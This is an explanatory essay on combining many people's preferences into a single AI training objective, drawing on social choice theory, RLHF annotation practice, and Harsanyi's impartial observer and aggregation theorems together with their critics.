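# Aggregating many people's preferences into one AI objective: the impartial observer, social choice, and values that depend on context

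## What would it mean to build one AI objective from many people's preferences?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values. The simplest version of the problem has one user with one set of wishes. In practice, a company releases a model to a large public whose members disagree about how frank an assistant should be on medicine, sex or politics, and about what it should refuse to do. Preference aggregation is the attempt to combine what all these people want into one objective, a single scoring rule that developers build or train the system to maximise.

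The theory of combining many people's preferences is much older than AI. Condorcet and Borda defended rival voting systems in eighteenth-century France, and in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern mathematical form. It is now called social choice theory, and it studies procedures that turn individual votes, rankings or levels of welfare into collective decisions.

### Three people and three answers

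Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to come off an antidepressant without seeing a doctor. The assistant could give a full answer (a schedule for reducing the dose), give a guarded answer (the risks of withdrawal, with advice to see a doctor first), or refuse. Ruth and Mei rank the full answer first, the guarded answer second and the refusal last. Tomas ranks the guarded answer first, then the refusal, then the full answer.

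A preference is one person's ranking of two options as better, worse or equally good. Rankings carry only *ordinal* information, which is the order of the options but not how strongly the person prefers one to another. Economists measure that strength using gambles. Suppose Ruth would be just as content with the guarded answer for certain as with a lottery that gives her a 90% chance of the full answer and a 10% chance of a refusal. Her preferences can then be represented by assigning 10 to the full answer, 9 to the guarded answer and 0 to the refusal. A utility function assigns numbers like these so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average (expected) number. It carries *cardinal* information because the sizes of the gaps between the numbers can be compared. For Ruth, the gap between the full and guarded answers is a ninth of the gap between the guarded answer and a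 refusal.

| | Full answer | Guarded answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Mei | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Tomas | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 28 | 8 |

An aggregation rule takes many people's preferences and returns one collective ranking, score or choice. Majority voting on each pair of answers puts the full answer first, because it beats each of the others by two votes to one. Adding up the utilities puts the guarded answer first, because Tomas's strong objection to the full answer outweighs the other two people's mild preference for it.

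Tomas's choices between gambles don't fix the size of his units. If we divide his numbers by ten, they predict his choices exactly as well as before, but the totals become 20, 19 and 0.8, and the full answer again has the highest total. Adding people's numbers therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person gains or loses more than another, and evidence about each person's own gambles cannot supply it. Real surveys have the same problem. In 2025 OpenAI asked participants to rank four candidate answers to value-laden prompts, which yields ordinal data. In follow-up work, OpenAI examined participants' ratings of criteria for a good answer, from −10 to 10, where the size of the number recorded how much they cared. These ratings look cardinal, but one participant's 7 may not mean the same as another's.

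All three people rank the guarded answer above the refusal. The Pareto principle, also called unanimity, requires the collective ranking to place one option above another if everyone prefers it. This requirement is modest, and here it doesn't determine where the full answer ranks.

### Where training pools people's judgments

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs. To train it, developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask them to pick the better one, and adjust the model until the answers people picked tend to score higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

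A reward model gives each answer one score even though annotators disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that fitting a reward to such data aggregates the annotators' judgments and is no longer pure statistical estimation. The arithmetic resembles an old voting rule. Fitting the reward is only one of the places where developers decide whose view prevails.

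AI developers influence whose preferences count when they hire annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI recruited annotators for InstructGPT, an early RLHF-trained language model. The researchers tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and wrote openly that "we are aligning to our preferences". Anthropic's researchers, in work from the same year as InstructGPT, did not filter annotators by agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

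Developers then pool the annotators' judgments. If sixty annotators out of a hundred prefer the full answer to the guarded one, developers can record either that the full answer is better or that 60% preferred it. The first option discards the other forty judgments before training starts. Coyne finds this reasonable where disagreement is noise around a single standard, and wrong where developers want to know how opinions vary.

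The third place is the writing of principles. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles (the "constitution"), and a language model judges outputs against it in place of human annotators. Halpern and colleagues note that this moves the aggregation problem up one level, since somebody must still decide what goes on the list and how to resolve conflicts within it. The developer can decide this itself. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI writes and revises its own Model Spec, a public document of values and rules, and takes in some public feedback. The developer can also ask outsiders. The process in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) identifies a target population, collects principles from it, and then trains a model.

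### What people mean by "preference"

The example oversimplified by giving Ruth one ranking. What an assistant should do for her depends on what it is supposed to track, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets. He introduces them mainly for one person and one AI system, and each target after the first addresses a problem with the earlier ones.

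| Target | What the system does | Trouble that Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user literally tells it to do | Literal obedience, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Addiction, malice, and low hopes after a life of deprivation all shape behaviour |
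| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | A well-informed person can still want to harm someone |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the user | Something can be in my interest without my being entitled to it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | People disagree about the values and about who should choose them |

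Gabriel favours principles, partly because they can combine the other options, for instance by letting people direct the system within limits that protect everyone else.

Only two of the six targets have "preference" in their names, but writers on alignment use the word for much more than those two. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish three senses. A *welfare preference* concerns what is good for me. An *all-things-considered preference* concerns what is good overall, including for other people and by moral standards. A *goodness-of-a-kind judgment* concerns which answer is better of its kind, such as more helpful or less toxic. Ruth can give three different rankings without contradicting herself. For her own use, she wants the full answer. When she considers people in crisis who might read the same schedule, she thinks assistants in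 general should give the guarded one. If an annotation form asks her which answer is least likely to cause harm, she may well choose the refusal.

Pooling welfare preferences means estimating how much good an answer does across the people it affects, which requires comparing gains and losses between people. All-things-considered preferences already include a view about other people's interests, so pooling them is closer to holding a vote among rival moral opinions. Mixing the two kinds of preference causes trouble. For example, Tomas may never take an antidepressant and may simply want nobody to receive the full answer. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls this a "nosy" preference. If it is included in a sum of welfare, his disapproval of what Ruth reads offsets the benefit she gets from reading it.

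Judgments of whether something is good of its kind are more like instrument readings than expressions of taste, and more readings help only if the instrument can detect what is being measured. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators who mostly fail to notice certain demeaning or antisemitic content. A majority of them will label it harmless, and hiring more of the same people will not help. The paper suggests giving more weight to the people the harm affects most, which makes sense for detecting harm but would be odd in a poll of tastes. In another of its examples, most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted short stories. Counting users equally is fine for measuring immediate enjoyment, but a decision about what the model should do must also consider the stories' writers, and one might want to give them a veto.

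By their account, most RLHF data are of the third kind, because annotators answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions. If that is right, a developer who pooled the data perfectly would still not learn what is good for users or what the public thinks is right.

### What one objective demands

A scoring rule attaches a number to every option, and numbers have properties that the opinions of a group may lack.

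Any two numbers can be compared, so a ranking based on numerical scores has to be *complete*, meaning that for every pair of options, either one is better or the two are equal. Unanimity alone doesn't produce a complete ranking. In the example, it ranks guarded above refusal but leaves the other two pairs unranked. Completeness is a lot to ask even of one person, who may compare two careers and find that neither is better, but not consider them equal.

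Numbers also cannot run in a circle. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, so the ranking must be *free of cycles*. Majorities obey no such law. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
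| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Among 23 voters, A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Each voter ranks the three options consistently, yet no option beats both of the others.

The remaining requirement is that the objective stay *the same across contexts and over time*. The function from inputs to scores stays fixed, but the scores can still depend on context. A reward model takes in the prompt along with the answer, so it can score a frank answer highly for a user who mentions being a nurse and poorly for one who mentions being twelve. A circumstance missing from the input cannot change the ranking, even if it would change a person's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that the usual methods treat preferences as static, so the system remains governed by the judgments people gave when developers collected the data. They say these methods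 also treat preferences as asocial, meaning independent of other people's preferences and of social norms.

Constancy also has a drawback, which *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) studies in a simple model. In the model, a group scores each option by a weighted sum of its features and reuses the same weights for one decision after another. If the weights favour frankness over caution, Tomas can lose on every question of this type, whereas a fresh vote on each might have given him a chance to persuade somebody.

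### Having a rule and having authority

Whether an aggregation rule exists is a separate question from why anyone should accept its results. Finding a rule is almost trivial if it doesn't have to meet any further conditions. When three people vote between two options, there are eight possible patterns of votes, and a rule can assign each pattern a win for either option or a tie. By the counting method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, that makes 3⁸, or 6,561, different rules, including some that ignore the votes altogether.

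Even well-known voting rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues apply three of them to their 23 ballots. The Borda rule, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, ranks C first with 25 points, then B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by discarding the narrowest majority, A's over B, and ranks B first, then C, then A. Each option wins under one rule, and the ballots give no basis for choosing among the rules.

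So the authority has to come from an argument, and any such argument holds only under certain conditions. Even majority voting between two options has three different defences. The first is procedural, that the rule treats all voters alike and both options alike. The second is that a majority can be more accurate than its individual members. If three people judge a matter of fact independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78% of the time, but if each is right less than half the time, the majority is right even less often. The third is that majority voting satisfies the most people, but this maximises total utility only if everyone has an equal stake. In the first table, Tomas has ten points at stake between the full and the guarded answer while Ruth and Mei have one each, so the third defence fails there and the procedural one still holds.

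Coyne makes a similar distinction among the roles annotators can play. They may be extending the designers' own judgment, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may be supplying evidence, whose weight depends on how much they know. Or they may hold authority, so that their verdict is binding because of who they are. Coyne argues that to hold authority, annotators must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer probably has to consent to being bound. A pool that recruiters have screened for agreement with the company cannot meet the first condition.

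Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), argue that neither RLHF nor constitutional AI gives morally controversial outputs enough evidential or political support. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) replies that these are techniques for putting constraints into a system, and that deciding what the constraints should be is a separate task. The reply seems right about the techniques, but it doesn't settle what the constraints should be. A fully democratic process wouldn't settle that either, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. *Position* (2026) therefore distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces.

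Gabriel's own answer is to look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. Even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reason, and building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on them. One test he considers is which principles people would choose if they did not know which person they were going to be.

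## Can an impartial observer who might be anyone settle the objective?

Economists have turned this test into a theorem in which an impartial observer ranks the options by the average of everyone's utilities, the result that the designer of a single objective would hope for. The proof is short, but the difficulty is in its assumptions, especially that every impartial observer would compare people's lives in the same way.

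### From Smith's spectator to Harsanyi's observer

Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, traces the idea of an impartial observer to Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) and to a watered-down version of Kant's ethics. In both traditions, a moral judgment about collective life should not depend on who makes it. Smith imagined an impartial spectator, a bystander who enters into other people's feelings without taking sides.

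In 1945 the economist William Vickrey sketched an economic version of the idea. He imagined someone choosing which of several economies to join, knowing how each distributes income and having an equal chance of becoming any of its members. John Harsanyi made much the same argument in 1953, apparently without knowing of Vickrey's. The equal chance turns a choice between societies into a choice between gambles, and economists already had a theory of rational choice between gambles.

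Suppose there are two economies with two members each. The first pays both members 49,000 a year, and the second pays one member 100,000 and the other 4,000. An observer who values income in proportion to its amount compares an average of 49,000 with an average of 52,000 and joins the second economy. A more cautious observer, whose utility is the square root of income in thousands, compares an average utility of 7 with one of 6 and joins the first. Both observers are impartial, so Vickrey's argument produces one ranking only if everybody has the same attitude to risk, an assumption Mongin finds hard to accept.

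The impartiality of Vickrey's observer is also odd, because she forgets her position but keeps her own tastes. If Ruth from the earlier example were this observer, she would imagine herself in Tomas's circumstances but without his objections, so she would still want the assistant to give the full answer about the antidepressant.

Harsanyi changed this in a footnote in 1955. His observer has to judge each position "in terms of the attitudes and tastes of the individual actually holding" it. Ruth must now imagine being Tomas and disliking the full answer as much as he does. This requires an *extended preference*, which ranks being one person in one situation against being another person in another situation. Harsanyi did not work out the argument formally until 1977.

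### The theorem, step by step

Mongin rebuilds Harsanyi's argument from four assumptions:

1. *Expected-utility rationality*: each observer ranks gambles over extended alternatives ("being person j in situation x") by their expected utility.
2. *Equal Chance*: an observer judges situation x morally better than situation y exactly when she would rather have an equal chance of being anyone in x than an equal chance of being anyone in y.
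3. *Consideration of Others*: when an observer compares being j in x with being j in y, she follows j's own preference.
4. *Uniformity of Extended Preference*: all observers have the same extended preferences.

Take one observer and a society of n people. By the rationality assumption, there is a function v that gives a number v(x, j) to being person j in situation x, and the observer values any gamble at the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Equal Chance gives each life a probability of 1/n, so the observer's moral score for situation x is

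w(x) = (1/n) × [v(x, 1) + v(x, 2) + … + v(x, n)].

Now hold the person fixed. Consideration of Others makes v(x, j) rise and fall with j's own ranking of situations, so it is a utility function for j, and we can write it as uⱼ(x). The moral score is then the average of individual utilities:

w(x) = (1/n) × [u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)].

If everyone has the same v, everyone who takes the observer's position reaches the same w, so society has one objective.

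Without Uniformity, the first three steps still go through, but separately for each observer. Observer i ends up with

wᵢ(x) = (1/n) × [uᵢ₁(x) + uᵢ₂(x) + … + uᵢₙ(x)],

where uᵢⱼ is a utility function for person j that observer i has put on her own scale. Mongin calls this the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. He adds that Harsanyi's own exposition of 1977 may suggest that the first three assumptions are enough for the full result, and they aren't.

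*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) works through a two-person proof that shows exactly what an observer contributes when each person's preferences are already given. The same method applies to Ruth, Mei and Tomas. Put Ruth's preferences on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full answer), with the guarded answer at 0.9. The observer must place Ruth's scale on her own. Suppose she puts being Ruth with a refusal at 0.3 and being Ruth with the full answer at 0.8. The guarded answer must then be at 0.75, nine-tenths of the way from 0.3 to 0.8. The nine-tenths comes from Ruth's choices between gambles, but the observer has to supply the 0.3 and the 0.8 herself, because nothing about Ruth determines them.

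Mei has the same preferences as Ruth, so we can assume the observer treats her the same way. Ruth and Mei then each gain 0.05, or 0.1 in total, when the assistant gives the full answer instead of the guarded one. The guarded answer has the higher average if the observer thinks Tomas loses more than 0.1 from the change, and the full answer does if she thinks he loses less. She can know everything about how each of the three would choose and still not know whether his loss is more or less than 0.1.

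### Pork or beef

Mongin discusses an example from Amartya Sen with only two people and two options. A devout Muslim and a devout Hindu will share a meal, and the cook can serve pork or beef. We assume for simplicity that the Muslim has no objection to beef and the Hindu has none to pork. An observer judges that eating pork would lower the Muslim's utility by *a* units and that eating beef would lower the Hindu's by *b* units.

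| | Muslim | Hindu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve pork | −a | 0 | −a/2 |
| Serve beef | 0 | −b | −b/2 |

The acceptable meals can be set at 0 because only differences affect the comparison. Consideration of Others implies that a and b are both positive, because the Muslim prefers beef and the Hindu prefers pork, but it places no other limits on them. An observer with a = 3 and b = 2 scores pork at −1.5 and beef at −1, so she serves beef. Another observer, with a = 2 and b = 3, reverses those scores and serves pork.

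This is a nearly minimal case of the cross-cultural problem. The two observers agree about what each diner believes and prefers. Both follow the axioms and give themselves an even chance of being either diner, and neither needs to belong to either religion. They disagree only about whether it is worse to break Muslim law as a believing Muslim or to break Hindu law as a believing Hindu. Each tradition can rank its own violations, but neither ranking includes the other tradition's. Adding diners from other traditions adds more quantities like a and b. A developer who claimed to have derived an assistant's objective this way would have to explain whose a and b the system uses.

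### Would a complete psychology make observers agree?

In 1977 Harsanyi conceded that his axioms don't force all impartial observers to have the same extended preferences, as Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009) point out in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*. But he thought observers who knew enough about people's psychology, biology and culture would agree anyway.

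His reasoning depends on taking "being person j" to mean that the observer imagines being in situation x under the influence of whatever causes j's preferences, such as upbringing, wealth and temperament. General psychological laws determine how much satisfaction a person gets from a situation under given causes. These laws are the same for everyone, so the function from situations and causes to utilities must be the same too. If Harsanyi is right, a and b are matters of psychological fact, and at least one of the two observers at dinner is mistaken.

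An advantage of this account is that Harsanyi's observer can stay herself, because she only has to deduce the effects of certain causes. If she had to *become* the Muslim diner to judge his meal, it would be unclear whether she was still the one making the judgment.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that the inference to shared preferences confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose a Londoner compares her own life with a Parisian's. She can include the Parisian's upbringing, and the tastes it produced, in her description of the Parisian's life. Her own upbringing still affects how she judges that life, so listing every cause in the description of the options doesn't remove the causes that influence the person comparing them. Broome concludes that comparisons of well-being between people need some other basis.

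Mongin reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the psychological laws exist and that all observers know them. In his adaptation of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich, worried banker would prefer to be poor and lighthearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would prefer to be rich and worried like the banker. Similarly, a Londoner might wish to live in Paris with a Parisian's cultural tastes, and a Parisian might wish to live in London with a Londoner's appetite for success. All four can understand both lives perfectly, and none of them wants anything contradictory. Yet the banker and the shoemaker rank the same two extended alternatives in opposite orders.

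With a complete psychology, all observers would make the same predictions. They could all work out, if such comparisons make sense at all, that the shoemaker's life satisfies the shoemaker's preferences more than the banker's life satisfies the banker's. That doesn't mean any of them would rather be the shoemaker. According to Mongin, Harsanyi's argument establishes at most that informed observers assign the same amounts of utility, but the theorem requires them to have the same preferences.

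I find it hard to see a way around this for anyone who wants to build the objective out of preferences alone.

### Pooling the observers

If impartial observers disagree, one could try to aggregate their extended preferences. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) ask which rule could turn many people's extended preferences into a single ranking of lives by how well off the person living each one is. They start from comparisons that any theory of well-being should get right, such as that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave.

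The cautious choice is a unanimity rule proposed by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, under which one life is at least as good as another if everyone's extended preferences agree that it is. A single dissenter can therefore block a comparison. If one rational and informed person regards education as a curse, a life with more education no longer counts as better than an otherwise equal life with less. Greaves and Lederman expect that, for almost any two lives, even a medium-sized country would contain two people who rank them in opposite ways, so the rule would leave nearly all lives incomparable. In the dinner example, the rule can't rank the options if there is even one observer on each side.

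Other rules run into the same trouble. The paper's "Spinelessness Theorem" covers any rule that meets these conditions:

- it follows unanimous strict preferences;
- it treats people alike;
- its "better off than" relation is transitive, so that if A is better off than B and B than C, then A is better off than C;
- it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that its ranking of two lives depends only on how people rank those two.

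If people's possible preferences are diverse enough, every such rule gives each person a veto. Anyone who strictly prefers one life to another can stop the rule from ranking the second above the first. The theorem holds even if the rule leaves some pairs of lives unranked.

Greaves and Lederman advise defenders of extended preferences to give up independence. The Borda rule gives up independence, but it makes extended preferences look pointless, because anyone willing to give weight to an option's position in a ranking could compare Ruth with Tomas directly, by how high each outcome stands in their ordinary rankings. They think some relative of the Kemeny–Young rule is more promising. The Kemeny–Young rule picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings. For the 23 ballots in the previous section, that ranking is B, C, A, with 30 disagreements. A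 version for extended preferences would also have to use the strength of people's preferences, and Greaves and Lederman leave its construction to others.

Greaves and Lederman doubt that the effort will pay off. In a companion paper, *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2018), they argue that extended preferences make sense as a concept but are not a promising basis for comparing people's well-being. Even if someone found a suitable rule to replace the shared preferences that Harsanyi relied on, they would have to justify choosing it over its rivals, which is the kind of choice the observer was supposed to make unnecessary.

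### Why an equal chance?

Mongin finds two steps in Harsanyi's case for Equal Chance, which looks like the least controversial of the four assumptions. The first goes from impartiality to ignorance, by likening an impartial judge to someone who doesn't know who she is. The second goes from ignorance to equal probabilities, by relying on Laplace's principle that someone with no information should treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Statisticians and philosophers have long objected to that principle.

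John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) made choice behind a "veil of ignorance" famous, accepted the first step but rejected the second. He saw "no objective grounds in the initial situation" for assuming an equal chance of being anybody. His observer uses no probabilities. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's summary, she imagines being a representative of a social class instead of a particular individual, and she follows the *maximin* rule, choosing the society whose worst position is best.

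The two approaches can lead to very different choices. Suppose everyone in one society has an income of 10,000, while in another, 99% of people have 100,000 and the poorest 1% have 9,000. Maximin, applied to income, selects the first society. Harsanyi's observer selects the second unless falling from 10,000 to 9,000 hurts a person more than 99 times as much as rising from 10,000 to 100,000 helps.

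Rawls's objection to Equal Chance isn't enough to justify maximin. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who side with Harsanyi, call his reason for ruling out probabilities spurious, because an observer can use probabilities without accepting Laplace's principle. Mongin develops this middle position by giving each observer her own subjective probabilities of being each person, derived from her preferences. Her moral score is still a sum of utilities, but weighted by those probabilities, which will usually be unequal.

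The observer with a = 3 and b = 2 served beef at even odds. If she instead thinks she has a 70% chance of being the Hindu, pork has an expected loss of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and beef has an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so she serves pork. Two observers who agree on a and b could therefore still serve different meals if they assign different odds to being each person.

Many of Harsanyi's followers read Equal Chance as a principle of equal treatment, on which everyone ought to count equally, whatever an ignorant person would believe. Mongin does not dispute the principle, but he points out that expected-utility theory already supplies the adding up. If equal weights are also a moral premise, the theorem assumes most of what it was meant to prove.

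### Accidents of birth and chances in life

Harsanyi's observer faces two kinds of risk. She doesn't know who she will be, and the person she becomes may face real risks, as when a hospital allocates treatment by lottery. Harsanyi treated the two kinds as interchangeable. In a 2010 *Econometrica* paper, Grant and colleagues call them "accidents of birth" and "life chances", and work out what follows if they are not interchangeable.

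Suppose two patients need a hospital's only kidney machine. The hospital can give it to the first patient outright or toss a coin. Having the machine is worth 1 to either patient, and going without it is worth 0. An observer with an even chance of being each patient has a 50% chance of getting the machine under either policy, so Harsanyi's formula scores both at 0.5. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, and societies use lotteries to allocate school places, public housing and military service. Harsanyi replied that the "great lottery" of birth had already given everyone an equal chance.

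Grant and colleagues keep the rule that the observer adopts each person's preferences. They apply expected-utility reasoning to each kind of risk separately: individuals use it for the risks in their lives, and the observer uses it for the risk of being one person or another. (They also assume that no policy under consideration is one that everybody would reject in favour of another.) The observer's score for a policy is then

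V = z₁φ₁(U₁) + z₂φ₂(U₂) + … + zₙφₙ(Uₙ),

where zⱼ is her chance of being person j, Uⱼ is j's expected utility under the policy, and φⱼ is an increasing function that may bend. Harsanyi's average is the special case in which all these functions are straight lines. If each φ is a square root instead, giving the machine to the first patient scores ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5, while the coin toss scores ½√½ + ½√½, or about 0.71. This observer prefers the coin toss, and she has broken none of the rules.

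The functions can also differ from person to person, which allows for different attitudes to risk. Suppose the observer thinks that being Ida with any given share of a prize is as good as being Jon with the same share. Ida values a 50% chance of the whole prize as much as half the prize for certain. Jon, who dislikes risk more, values that chance only as much as a third of the prize for certain. An observer who respects both attitudes should prefer to face the gamble as Ida. Harsanyi's formula rules this out because it gives both of them the same utility for the whole prize and the same utility for receiving nothing, so the gamble has to be equally good for both.

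The averaging formula holds again if the observer is indifferent between life chances and accidents of birth. Grant and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption", and it is as much a moral assumption as a requirement of consistency. Without it, observers may disagree even if they all know exactly how well off everyone would be, because their attitudes to the risk of being one person or another can differ. Vickrey's observers disagree about incomes for the same reason.

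### What the observer can still settle

Each observer who accepts rationality, Equal Chance and Consideration of Others still has to rank societies by an average of individual utilities, though she chooses the scales for those utilities. Observers might also agree if they started from an objective measure of well-being instead of preferences. Mongin thinks this is the more plausible route to a common formula, but the measure would already have to include comparisons between people, and the case for adding it up would rest on philosophical argument rather than a theorem.

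Some questions have the same answer for every observer. If the cook can serve lentils, which neither diner minds, lentils score 0 and beat both pork and beef for any positive a and b. That answer follows from the Pareto principle, without an observer.

The impartial observer helps when people's interests conflict and observers disagree only within limits about how one person's loss compares with another's. Suppose nine Muslims and one Hindu are at the table, and each observer uses the same a for every Muslim. The average loss is 9a/10 if pork is served and b/10 if beef is served, so every observer serves beef unless she thinks the Hindu's loss is more than nine times a Muslim's. The two observers who disagreed over the dinner for two agree about this one, but with five Muslims and five Hindus they disagree again. How much can be settled therefore depends on how far apart a and b may reasonably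 be, and none of the four assumptions limits that.

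## Why does the argument so often end in a weighted sum, and who sets the weights?

Harsanyi also had an argument that needs no imagined observer. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he proved what economists now call the aggregation theorem. It concerns a planner (an official, a committee or an AI system) choosing on behalf of people whose preferences are already given. If the planner chooses consistently and respects unanimity, the planner must in effect be using a weighted sum of people's utilities, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

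### A proof for two people

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, uses these premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The planner also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the planner. If, in addition, someone strictly prefers it, the planner strictly prefers it too.

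The third premise is the Pareto principle, applied to gambles as well as to certain outcomes. It follows that we can write the planner's utility as

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where uⱼ is person j's utility and every weight wⱼ is positive. (Harsanyi's 1955 version assumed only that the planner is indifferent whenever everyone is, which leaves room for negative weights.) The theorem fails if people disagree about how likely the outcomes are.

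Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics, and it works for Ruth and Tomas. Suppose the assistant answers each of them privately, and Tomas now cares only about the answer he gets. Each rates the possible answers on their own scale, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ruth rates the guarded answer 0.9, and Tomas rates a refusal 0.8. The planner assigns a score of 1 if both get their best answers and 0 if both get their worst. We want to find x, the score the planner assigns to giving Ruth the guarded answer and Tomas a refusal.

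Compare two ways of using a coin:

- *Together*: on heads, Ruth gets the guarded answer and Tomas gets a refusal. On tails, both get their worst answers.
- *Apart*: on heads, Ruth gets the guarded answer and Tomas gets his worst. On tails, Tomas gets a refusal and Ruth gets her worst.

Ruth has the same chances under Together as under Apart, and so does Tomas. Both are indifferent, so the planner must be too. Together is worth x/2 to the planner, and Apart is worth half the sum of its two outcomes' values, so x equals that sum.

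Now take the first outcome of Apart. Ruth is as content with the guarded answer as with a 90% chance of her best answer and a 10% chance of her worst, and Tomas gets his worst answer in any case. By the Pareto principle, the planner must value this outcome at 0.9w, where w is the planner's score for giving Ruth her best answer and Tomas his worst. In the same way, the second outcome is worth 0.8v, where v is the score for giving Tomas his best answer and Ruth her worst. So

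x = 0.9w + 0.8v.

Ruth and Tomas supply the 0.9 and 0.8, and the planner supplies w and v. Repeating the argument for the outcome in which both get their best answers gives w + v = 1. A planner with w = 0.5 and a planner with w = 0.99 both satisfy every premise.

This proof assumes that the planner can combine any answer for Ruth with any answer for Tomas. Harsanyi relied on the same assumption without stating it. Later proofs avoid it, but without it the weights may not be unique. In the original example, where Ruth, Mei and Tomas all get the same answer, Ruth and Mei have identical preferences, so it makes no difference how their combined weight is split between them. If each of them has a weight of 1 and Tomas has a weight of t, the full answer scores 20 and the guarded answer scores 18 + 10t, so the guarded answer wins if t is above 0.2 and loses if t is below 0.2.

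Another consistency condition narrows the choice of weights a little. Suppose a developer pools users' preferences country by country and then merges the countries. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, require the merged group to prefer one option to another whenever both of the groups being merged do. Under some technical conditions, each person must then carry the same weight in every group they belong to. Giving everybody a weight of 1 meets this requirement, but so does giving each person a weight of one divided by their country's population, which gives Iceland as much influence as India.

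### From the theorem to an AI system's objective

Some AI safety writers use the theorem to argue about how AI systems should be designed. A system with a single objective ranks gambles by their expected score, and it would be perverse for it to choose one option when everyone affected prefers another. Its objective must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and a designer who gives it any other objective should expect it to sometimes make a choice that everyone rejects.

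Suppose one policy gives each of two people a utility of 4.9, while another tosses a coin and gives one person 10 and the other 0. Both people expect 5 from the coin toss, so both prefer it. A designer who cares about equality scores each outcome as the total utility minus half the gap between the two people. The first policy scores 9.8, and the coin toss scores 10 − 5 = 5 however it lands, so the system picks the first policy even though both people prefer the coin toss.

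This is a real drawback, but whether it shows the designer is wrong depends on how much unanimity about a gamble should count. The two people agree only because neither knows who will lose. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, whom Greaves lists among the critics of this premise, argue that a planner should decide as if fully informed, and a fully informed planner would know that one of the two people had every reason to object to the toss. The argument also assumes a fixed group of people with fixed preferences, but an AI assistant's users change, and so do their preferences.

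*The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies the theorem to RLHF. It adds the condition that the planner treats users symmetrically, and uses the result to justify learning a reward that adds up users' utilities. But by the paper's own account, its utilities cover definite outcomes, not gambles. That is a large gap, because the proof above used gambles at every step. A ranking of definite answers doesn't show how strong a preference is, so a developer who wants to add up utilities must get that information somewhere else.

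### Do these numbers measure wellbeing?

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Ruth's utilities record her choices between gambles, and those choices don't show why she rates the guarded answer at 9 out of 10. It may help her almost as much as the full answer, or it may help her only half as much and she rates it highly because she dreads a refusal.

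The difference affects what the assistant does. If Ruth and Mei were more willing to take risks and rated the guarded answer at 4, with everything else in the first table unchanged, the full answer would win by 20 to 18. Their attitude to risk would then have decided the result, and Arrow and Rawls both complained that attitudes to gambling have no moral significance.

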